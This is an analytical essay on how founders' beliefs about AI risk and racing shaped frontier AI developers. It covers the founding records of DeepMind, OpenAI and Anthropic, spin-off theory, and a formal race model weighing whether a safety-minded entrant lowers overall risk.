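# Founder Worldviews and Strategic Lock-In at Frontier AI Developers

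## What do imprinting and strategic lock-in mean?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several of today's developers were started by small groups who already had firm opinions about the technology. A founding worldview is what the founders believed at the start about AI's risks and timing, their rivals and their own role. Organisational researchers use the term imprinting when conditions during a short sensitive period, such as founding, shape an organisation in ways that last after those conditions have changed. Strategic lock-in occurs when a company keeps to a strategy because leaving it has become difficult or unthinkable, whether or not it is still the best one.

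Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a concrete reason to apply these ideas to AI. Its founders left OpenAI worried about safety, and in a 2023 statement of its views the company warned that competitive races could lead companies or governments to deploy untrustworthy AI. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or spend less on safety, because rivals may get ahead. Anthropic is now one of the leading developers in that race. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public in what Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the biggest such offering ever. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the company expects to keep about $117 billion from that offering and a private sale alongside it.

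Anthropic's leaders see no contradiction here. They rely on the entry argument, that safety-minded people should be among those who build advanced AI because others will build it anyway. They also hope for a "race to the top", Anthropic's name for the idea that one developer's safety practices will push rivals to match them. An outsider who watches the company raise money and train larger models cannot easily tell whether it does so because of this reasoning.

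Safe Superintelligence may become a second example. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024 with one goal and one product in mind. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, recounts that they meant to stay out of the contest over product updates and model rankings, an approach they called "scale in peace". In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake, and Safe Superintelligence announced that the money would let it multiply its computing power tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) noted that the company still had no product and no revenue. More computing power fits the founders' original plan quite well, but it would also fit a company that has started to feel pressure from its rivals.

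### The developers

Seven developers come up repeatedly in what follows. They differ in age, in legal form and in how much say their founders still have.

| Developer | Founding year | Founders | Who leads now (December 2026) | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Unit of Alphabet, Google's listed parent |
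| Meta's AI effort | 2013 (research lab); 2025 (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | Mark Zuckerberg, with Yann LeCun in 2013 and Alexandr Wang in 2025 | Alexandr Wang, under Zuckerberg | Unit of Meta Platforms, a listed company |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Sam Altman | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah | Dario Amodei | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 |
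| xAI (SpaceXAI since July 2026) | 2023 | Elon Musk and eleven others | Elon Musk | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Liang Wenfeng | Private Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Ilya Sutskever | Private company |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects.

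Even the column of founders is open to dispute. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, and the company says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder. Yet *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company's share prospectus leaves him out of the group of seven who will decide how the founders' special share votes. Mann is therefore a founder in the historical sense but not in the legal sense, a distinction that matters for the later question of whether a founder's beliefs or a founder's votes keep a company on its path.

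### What counts as an imprint

Living things go through periods when their surroundings affect them more than usual. Tilcsik, in *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?*, treats this sensitivity as the important part of imprinting, rather than the act of following a leader, as ducklings follow their mother. In a 2013 review, he and Christopher Marquis applied the idea to organisations. They define imprinting as a process in which an organisation goes through a brief period of being unusually open to influence, takes on features that reflect its environment during that time, and keeps those features after the environment has changed a good deal. Most later work uses this definition.

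*Theorizing Historical Processes* (Marquis, 2019) lists regulation, economic conditions and available technology among the things that can imprint an organisation. For an AI developer, the list would also include which rival was ahead in the founding year and what the founders' friends feared. Imprints can therefore come from more than the founders' opinions, though founders are an obvious way for the mood of a period to enter a company.

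A founder who still holds his old opinion is at most a case of imprinting in one person. To show that an imprint has persisted in the company, one has to find the opinion's influence in things that do not depend on him from day to day, such as whom the company hires, what its legal documents require, and how it spends its budget. The company's surroundings must also have changed, because behaving the same way in the same conditions is not evidence for or against imprinting.

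Marquis counts going public and changing the main business as sensitive periods, along with founding, which makes the theory hard to test on AI developers in 2026. SpaceX, which includes xAI, went public in June and Anthropic in November, and Parekh expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. A proponent of imprinting could attribute any change in how Anthropic now operates to a new sensitive period, and any lack of change to the earlier imprint. Because the theory can fit either outcome, a test is informative only if researchers specify the sensitive periods and the features they will track before looking at what happened.

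### Three things that resemble imprinting

Imprinting occurs when a habit outlasts the conditions that formed it. For example, a woman who grew up under wartime rationing may still save string sixty years later, when she has plenty. Other kinds of persistence look similar but have different causes and need different remedies.

Path dependence means that early steps increase the benefit of further steps in the same direction. Someone buys a cordless drill, then a saw that takes the same battery, then a sander. Each purchase makes another tool from the same maker the cheaper choice, even if the buyer doesn't care about the brand. Anthropic's arrangement with the chip company Broadcom shows some path dependence. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it and, as Zinner reports, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026. Ties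 like these make it easier to continue a strategy that needs enormous computing power, whatever anyone believed in 2021.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in, as when the owner of an old car pays for a new gearbox because he has just paid for a clutch. Because the course has to be failing, escalation is hard to show at a growing company. Meta is one company to watch for it. Zuckerberg has bet more than $100 billion on AI, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". That warning concerns the size of the stakes. Escalation would begin only if the bet went wrong and Meta raised it to rescue the money already spent.

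Plain inertia means keeping an arrangement because changing it is a nuisance, even when there is no growing payoff and there are no losses to recover. Many people keep the bank account they opened as students for this reason, and they switch without regret once the branch closes. Inertia looks weak as a general account of AI developers, since they reorganize all the time. For example, xAI merged with SpaceX and took the name SpaceXAI five months later (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). But a company can change its name and owner without ever revisiting its view of AI risk.

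Any of these processes can end in strategic lock-in. Path dependence makes a strategy costly to abandon, while an imprint makes abandoning it unthinkable, in the sense that nobody proposes it. The opposite of lock-in is course correction, a deliberate change of strategy in response to evidence that the old one is wrong. For developers, the most debated correction is pacing, deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

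### Four explanations for the same conduct

If a developer whose founders feared a race keeps racing for years, at least four explanations would fit, and they are hard to tell apart from outside.

The founders' beliefs may simply have persisted. If so, developers that face the same rivals, investors and laws should still act differently where their founders believed different things. These differences should be clearest in decisions that cost money, and they should outlast the founders' time in charge, because staff now share the founders' beliefs and company rules reflect them.

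Competition could lock in a developer's strategy regardless of what anyone there believes. A developer that holds back loses customers, researchers and investors to those that do not, and governments may press it to keep ahead of other countries. If competition is the cause, companies with very different founding worldviews should end up doing the same things, and they should speed up or slow down when their rivals do. Safe Superintelligence is a useful case because it has had no customers to lose. If it starts timing its releases to answer OpenAI's or Google's, competition is the likelier cause. If it grows on a schedule set by its own research results, the founders' plan remains a good explanation.

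It is also possible that nobody can stop the founders. Supervoting shares, which carry far more votes than their economic stake and are usually held by founders, give Musk 84% of the votes at SpaceX, by Parekh's figures. At Anthropic, a single special share carries 50.1% of shareholder votes, so no one can outvote Dario Amodei and six colleagues, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. But shareholder votes are only part of control at Anthropic, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the board. Shortly before the listing, that majority was four of seven seats, one of them vacant, according to loops (2026) in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

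When a founder changes his mind, the company's response shows whether his influence comes from voting control or from beliefs imprinted on its staff and rules. A deeply imprinted company should follow him slowly, while one that merely obeys him should change direction at once. Meta came close to the second case in 2025, when a phone call between Zuckerberg and Wang led to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Founder control made that change easier, so control alone is not evidence of a fixed strategy.

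The remaining possibility, which critics of the developers tend to skip, is that the founders were right and still are. A company that keeps a correct belief is not locked in. Support for this explanation would include early forecasts by the founders that later came true, and people with no stake in the company, or with a quite different history, who reach the same view from the same evidence. Wang's route to Meta had little to do with the safety worries of Anthropic's founders, yet Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that by November 2026 he too was warning that humanity may lose control of AI. This supports the belief only weakly, because executives in one industry read each other's statements, and a man in charge of a huge AI budget has reasons to describe the technology as momentous.

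A founder who starts a company because he expects others to build advanced AI anyway adds one more competitor and gives the others another reason to hurry. His forecast of a race then comes true partly because he acted on it. This shows that the race is real, but it is much harder to find out whether the race would have been as fast without him.

Some events would pull the four explanations apart:

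| Explanation | Rivals slow down | Founders leave | Founders change their minds | Strong contrary evidence appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' beliefs persist | Strategy stays | Strategy stays; staff and rules carry it on | Company follows slowly | Insiders explain it away |
| Competition forces every company the same way | Developer slows too | Strategy stays while rivals press on | Rivals' pressure pulls the company back | Little changes until rivals move |
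| Founders hold the votes | Founders decide | New controllers may choose differently | Company turns quickly | It counts only if it persuades the founders |
| Original belief is still correct | Plans change where they rested on what rivals did | Newcomers weigh the same facts and keep the strategy | Well-informed people object | Strategy changes; if not, this explanation fails |

The explanations can also both be true. Founders with secure voting control may preserve a belief that competition would otherwise have worn away, in which case the belief and the voting control are each partly responsible for the result.

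Google DeepMind shows how hard the test is to apply. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A founder's departure from day-to-day command is one of the events in the table. But Kavukcuoglu was hardly an outsider, having spent 13 years at DeepMind and set up its deep learning team, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. If the unit's approach to risk stays the same, the cause could be an imprint on its staff or steady pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. A change would be just as hard to explain. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*,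 found two competing accounts of why Hassabis stepped back, and Google had reasons to hurry whoever was in charge. Its next flagship model was by then months late, and Nolan lists senior researchers who had left for OpenAI and Anthropic.

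## What did the founders believe about AI risk and racing?

Founders' writings from the time are better evidence of their original beliefs than their later accounts. They retell the company's story to reporters, investors and courts, each time for a purpose. The amount of early writing that survives varies widely by company. OpenAI's founders left many private emails. Anthropic's founders published their views in full only two years after they began, and most of what outsiders know about DeepMind's start comes from interviews more than ten years later.

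The same five questions apply to every company: how dangerous the founders thought advanced AI would be, how soon they expected it, who they believed must not build it first, why they believed their own group should build it, and what limits they accepted on themselves.

### DeepMind, 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can do. Few investors were interested in AI then. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) traces the company's first major investment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and a leading figure among people who worried about the technology. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to use chess to get Thiel's interest. Thiel and his firm soon invested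 £1.4 million.

Legg's public answers from 2011 are the best evidence of what a DeepMind founder thought at the time. He gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He ranked AI as the number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He was much less sure whether human extinction would follow soon after human-level AI. He wrote that the chance was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

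Legg also doubted that anyone could make AI safe through theory alone. Nobody yet knew how a human-level system would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its dangers to be very shaky. That doubt can easily become a reason to build such systems in order to study them, and Anthropic's founders later openly adopted this reasoning. Legg also feared a race, though he named no rival. He thought an arms race might result if large companies or governments started to panic in secret.

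It is harder to tell when the founders came to hold their reason for trusting themselves. Metz and colleagues write that the founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world, but this account dates from 2023, after ChatGPT had made early worries about AI look far-sighted.

The sale of DeepMind is better evidence of what its founders believed, because money was at stake. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he saw as the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Then Google paid $44 million for the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and Hassabis concluded that a small company could not keep its researchers when buyers like Google wanted them. According to Metz and colleagues, he and his co-founders set two conditions for a sale: no military use of DeepMind's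 technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee its AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions, and they sold to Google instead.

If that account is right, the founders gave up money for a belief. But it relies on what people remembered about ten years later, and Google had other attractions, such as its computers. Accounts differ even on the price. Metz and colleagues give it as $650 million, while R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) gives about $500 million.

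### OpenAI, 2015

Sam Altman made the entry argument most plainly in a private email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it couldn't be stopped, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world.

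The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects documents from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and from OpenAI's own blog posts. Both sides had reasons for what they released, and some emails refer to phone calls that left no record, but nobody writing in 2015 had a trial in mind.

The emails also show that Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI in May 2015. On 24 June he sent Musk a plan with a goal, a starting team of seven to ten people and a five-person governing group, and Musk replied "Agree on all". Metz and colleagues begin their account later, at Musk's birthday party in July, where Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page argued about whether AI would destroy humanity. Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and OpenAI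 followed. The argument may well have strengthened Musk's resolve, but Altman had already proposed the project and Musk had agreed to the plan.

The founders took the danger seriously but were rather vague about it. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". In November 2015 he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In the launch post of 11 December, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same day, the founders wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might arrive and hard to imagine how much damage it could do.

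One sentence of that post has since changed. In Conn's copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. OpenAI (2015) still hosts the post under its original date, but the version on its website in June 2026 ends the sentence at "possible", without the word "safely". The reason may be trivial, but a reader who relied on OpenAI's copy would think the founders had promised wide distribution without a safety condition.

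The founders had attached that condition in private as well. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk that publishing everything could make AI more dangerous. Sutskever answered that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. In public, OpenAI put the condition more mildly, writing on an early mission page that it expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private for safety reasons. So when OpenAI later published less, it was doing something its founders had foreseen, although many outsiders had heard only the promise to share.

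The founders were explicit that their rival was DeepMind. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman later wrote that they too feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In the emails, they assert this more than they argue for it. Hassabis had entered the field with safety worries of his own and had bargained for an ethics board. By R&D World's account, the board met once, with Musk present, and he came away thinking it was "basically bullshit".

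Fear of Google also shaped how OpenAI hired and raised money. Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to the new staff, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Belief still mattered to hiring, since one founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's lab, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. But the founders' beliefs are hard to separate from competition, because they believed above all that a competitor must not win.

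The founders revised a central technical belief within eighteen months, once larger experiments became possible. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive clusters of computers mattered less. By July 2017 he was arguing that hardware limited what researchers could discover. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and his timetable had AGI possibly arriving in roughly six to eight years. He thought the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Anthropic's 2026 share sales totaled more than ten times that amount. The founders kept their view of Google, and that view and the new belief about hardware together meant that a nonprofit would need far more money than it had planned for.

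That same month, Musk forwarded a news story about the Chinese government's plans for AI and said it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project.

Talks about the for-profit broke down in September 2017 over who would control it. Musk had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman replied that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. OpenAI gave much the same reason in its 2024 account of the break. But in the same email, Sutskever and Brockman also asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and admitted that the prospect of financial return had swayed their own judgement. The record contains evidence of both principle and ambition, and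 probably none of the four men could have fully separated the two.

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI formally stated its concern that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. These two commitments are compatible only if someone can determine which rivals qualify, and the Charter contains no test for that. The obvious candidate was DeepMind, which in 2016 had been the company Musk most wanted to beat.

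### Anthropic, 2021

Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and left the company soon afterwards with a group of colleagues. Accounts of why they left vary by source and date. *Anthropic AI*, by the researcher Andy Matuschak, quotes a Financial Times report from May 2021, within months of Anthropic's founding. Two people familiar with the split told the newspaper that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In 2023, Metz and colleagues, citing five people, reported that Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial, and that he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out before they gave up and left.

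In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei rejected part of this account. He denied that the group left over the Microsoft deal or over commercial work as such, and said the dispute was about how to build powerful AI carefully and in a way people could trust. He had an interest in saying so, since Anthropic had by then taken billions from Amazon and Google, but that does not make him wrong. None of the accounts suggests that his group objected to building large models. They had built one of the largest and wanted different people to make the decisions about the next one.

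Anthropic's first public statement of its aims, in May 2021, was mild. The company wanted research advances that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them for people's benefit. *Core views on AI safety* gave a fuller statement in March 2023, when Anthropic had just begun to offer Claude to the public, so the people stating these founding beliefs also had a product to launch.

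In it, the founders expected AI's impact to rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and thought this might begin within a decade. They based this on scaling laws, which some of them had worked out in 2019 and which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data. They described three cases instead of giving a numerical estimate of the danger. In the first, existing safety methods are largely enough. In the middle case, catastrophe is plausible but hard work can prevent it. In the worst case, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to provide evidence of this and help direct the world's efforts towards preventing such systems.

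Anthropic's founders differed most from OpenAI's in why they thought their own company should build advanced AI. Altman had argued that somebody better than Google should build it first. Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers need the most advanced models to work on. They wrote that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. They worried about races in general and did not name a company that must not win.

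The founders also accepted some limits. Anthropic generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable, and it kept the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research until its lead over public models shrank. It planned to promise that it would build models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards, which outside evaluators would check. The founders conceded that their overall view might be wrong and that their work on AI might bias them. By December 2023 they had a standard explanation for founding Anthropic, which Kaplan (2023) gave to a US Senate forum in nearly the same words in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*.

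### Founders with other starting points

Musk's reasoning when he launched xAI in July 2023 closely resembled Altman's in 2015. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but thought a pause was unrealistic, so he planned to build a better version himself, one that sought the truth and was curious about humanity. Sutskever and his co-founders at Safe Superintelligence also worried about the danger, but they concluded that their company should stay out of the race to release products.

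Fear of AI did little to motivate the other two founders. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an April 2016 New York Times request for comment that relayed Zuckerberg's views to Musk. Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and the idea that AI was a huge danger farfetched, saying that disease or violence was more likely to cause disaster. His refusal of DeepMind's conditions fits those remarks. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has talked in interviews mostly about curiosity and China's need to originate technology instead of following others.

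| Developer | How dangerous? | How soon? | Who must not win? | Why us? | Constraint accepted | When founders said so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Top risk of the century, for Legg | Even odds by 2028 | No named rival | They understood the risks | No military use; ethics board | 2011 for danger and timing; the rest retold in 2023 |
| OpenAI | A threat to humanity's safety | Unknown in public; about ten years or less in private | Google and DeepMind; any AGI dictator | A nonprofit with no shareholders | Board consent for risky releases; stop-and-assist clause | At the time, 2015–18 |
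| Anthropic | Possibly catastrophic | Perhaps within a decade | No named rival | Safety research needs frontier models | Little publishing on capabilities; planned safety thresholds | 2023, two years after founding |
| xAI | Enough to want a pause | Five or six years | OpenAI and Google | A truth-seeking AI | A design goal, with no clear limit on building | At launch, 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | The key technical problem of the age | "Within reach" | No named rival | One goal, no distractions | No product before safe superintelligence | At launch, 2024 |
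| Meta | Fears "farfetched" | No date | No named rival | AI as a useful tool | Refused DeepMind's conditions | 2016 remarks; the bid retold in 2023 |
| DeepSeek | Not a stated motive | Two, five or ten years | No one; China should lead too | Curiosity and original research | Open release of models | Interviews, 2023–24 |

### A chain of disagreements

OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which owned DeepMind. Amodei's group later left OpenAI to do the work differently and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had helped start OpenAI, set up xAI to compete with it, and Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Meta and DeepSeek do not fit this pattern. None of the new companies replaced the one its founders had objected to, so each disagreement added a developer.

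Other industries have grown in a similar way. Economists use the word spin-off for a company founded by employees who leave a firm in the same industry. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) reviewed evidence from several high-tech industries and found that disagreements often played a central part, though existing theories had ignored them. *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2010) developed this idea into a theory in which employees leave because they disagree with the firm over strategy, and need not have a secret invention to sell.

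Thompson and Chen (2011) worked out one version of this, in which a team of managers using one technology considers switching to another whose value is still unknown. Their opinions diverge over time. Most disagreements are too small to justify resigning, but a manager who disagrees strongly enough leaves to follow the strategy he prefers. Some leave to pursue a new idea that the firm has rejected, and others to continue an old one that it is abandoning.

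Anthropic fits the theory best. Its founders were employees who left as a group, by most accounts after the parent company changed strategy. Sutskever's departure from OpenAI fits too. OpenAI's founding fits only in part, since Sutskever came from Google but Altman did not, and Musk had invested in DeepMind. xAI fits the theory loosely. Musk was OpenAI's co-chair and a major donor, and he launched xAI more than five years after leaving the board. By OpenAI's account, he had also told its staff that he planned to build a competitor inside Tesla. A simpler explanation is that Musk wanted control of OpenAI and didn't get it.

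When people settle an argument by leaving to start a new company, that company begins with staff who already agree, and the old one loses its most determined critics. People at both companies may then find it easier to keep their beliefs. This is an inference from imprinting theory, and nobody seems to have measured it at the AI developers, but it would help explain how a founding worldview could survive without much testing from inside.

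The chain also makes it harder to say whose imprint a company carries. Anthropic's founders were already familiar with large language models. By their own account, they took with them a more careful way of building these models, which they thought OpenAI was losing. The worry that a race would leave no time for safety appears in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, published while Amodei worked there, and again in Anthropic's 2023 statement. So if Anthropic still acts on that worry, part of the imprint may date from OpenAI's early years rather than from Anthropic's founding in 2021.

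## Does “others will build it anyway” justify joining the race?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on the entry argument. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, Anthropic calls its own work on a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". The bet depends on four premises:

1. Advanced AI is coming whether or not this group builds it.
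2. Who builds it changes how dangerous it is.
3. Only developers at the frontier have much influence over how it turns out.
4. A new entrant does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

### Is it coming regardless?

Falling costs make it unlikely that any one group could prevent advanced AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview, Amodei estimated that the cost of a given level of model intelligence falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in two years, and many more organisations could afford to build it.

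In the same interview, though, Amodei said that until DeepSeek appeared, only three, four or maybe five companies, all American, could produce frontier models, and he gave ChinaTalk much the same count. With so few builders, one more or one fewer could change when advanced AI arrives, even if it would arrive eventually either way. A single government could also, in principle, have set rules for all of them. The premise that others would build it anyway was weaker still in 2015, when the only rival Altman named to Musk was Google.

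The argument for joining the race now depends more on China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. That reason is stronger than it was in 2021, when by his own account no Chinese company could compete at the frontier. Anthropic's leaders have kept their conclusion while some of their reasons for it changed. That could mean the conclusion was right, or that they would have found reasons to keep it whatever happened.

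### Does it matter who builds it?

Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model, how they test its safeguards, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has to believe this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for the systems ahead.

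They disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, and three cases Anthropic described in 2023 help show where they differ. In the easiest case, most competent developers can make AI safe, so it matters less who wins the race. In the worst case, careful and careless developers both fail, and a careful developer's warnings help only if the others then stop. Who builds AI therefore matters most in the middle case.

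One of the two reasons Anthropic gives for working at the frontier is research. Amodei told TIME in *Inside Anthropic* that finding out what the dangers are is "an empirical question", which requires building and studying powerful systems. Anthropic named Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, as one of the safety methods that need large models. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

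The other reason is influence over rivals. Amodei concedes that a company that is not in the lead can still pull others towards safer practices, though less strongly. This weakens the third premise, which supports staying close to the frontier better than leading it. A developer slightly behind the leaders might keep much of its influence while adding less to the speed of the race.

### A model of the race

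*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to work out how competition affects safety. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

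A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Each extra win is worth *s* times *e* to the team. But the cut also makes the wins the team would have had anyway, one race in *n*, more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

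With enmity (*e*) and *μ* both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. In the model, adding a team and fearing a particular winner both raise the risk, which is awkward for OpenAI's founders, who joined the race largely because they feared a DeepMind victory.

More knowledge also raises the risk, as the formulas give for *e* = *μ* = 1:

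| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When all capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so closer races are more dangerous. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak teams take the risks. In that case, if capability matters enough, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

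Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, showed that the harm from public information depends on the extreme assumption that a team with even the smallest advantage is certain to win. When luck plays a larger part, public information often makes the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The researchers also questioned the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous the more overall safety depends on the losers.

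*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that all teams have the same motives, whereas the entry argument is about a newcomer that cares more about safety. The model can still be used to estimate that newcomer's chances. With three teams and *e* = *μ* = 1, each team would normally choose a safety level of one third. If two teams do so and the newcomer insists on complete safety, the newcomer wins one race in 81. A careful entrant therefore has to accept less safety to have a real chance of winning.

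### How much acceleration would cancel the gain?

A small worked case puts the premises together. Call the chance of disaster without the entrant *r*₀. The entrant wins with probability *q* and carries a risk of *r*₁ if it does. Its presence also changes the other developers' risk by *d*, because they hurry or, more hopefully, because they copy its precautions. The chance of disaster with the entrant is *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × (*r*₀ + *d*). That is lower than *r*₀ only if

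*q*(*r*₀ − *r*₁) > (1 − *q*)*d*.

The left side is the benefit of sometimes having a safer winner, and the right side is the harm done in the races that the entrant loses. Suppose the original risk is 20%, the entrant's risk is 10% and its chance of winning is 25%. Entry then helps only if *d* stays below about 3.3 percentage points, which means the other developers' risk must stay below about 23.3%.

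The limit changes quickly with the assumptions. These figures are illustrative too, and all of them start from an original risk of 20%:

| Entrant's chance of winning | Limit on *d* if the entrant's risk is 10% | Limit on *d* if the entrant's risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 25% | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points |

The right-hand column matters because *r*₁ is the risk the entrant would run under the pressure of the race, which may be well above what its founders planned when they were not under that pressure. Across the rows, a better chance of winning makes entry easier to justify, so founders who accept the argument have a reason to buy more computing power and release models sooner, both of which are likely to increase *d*. The limits are also too lenient for an entrant that could cause a disaster without winning, because the inequality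 counts only disasters that the winner causes.

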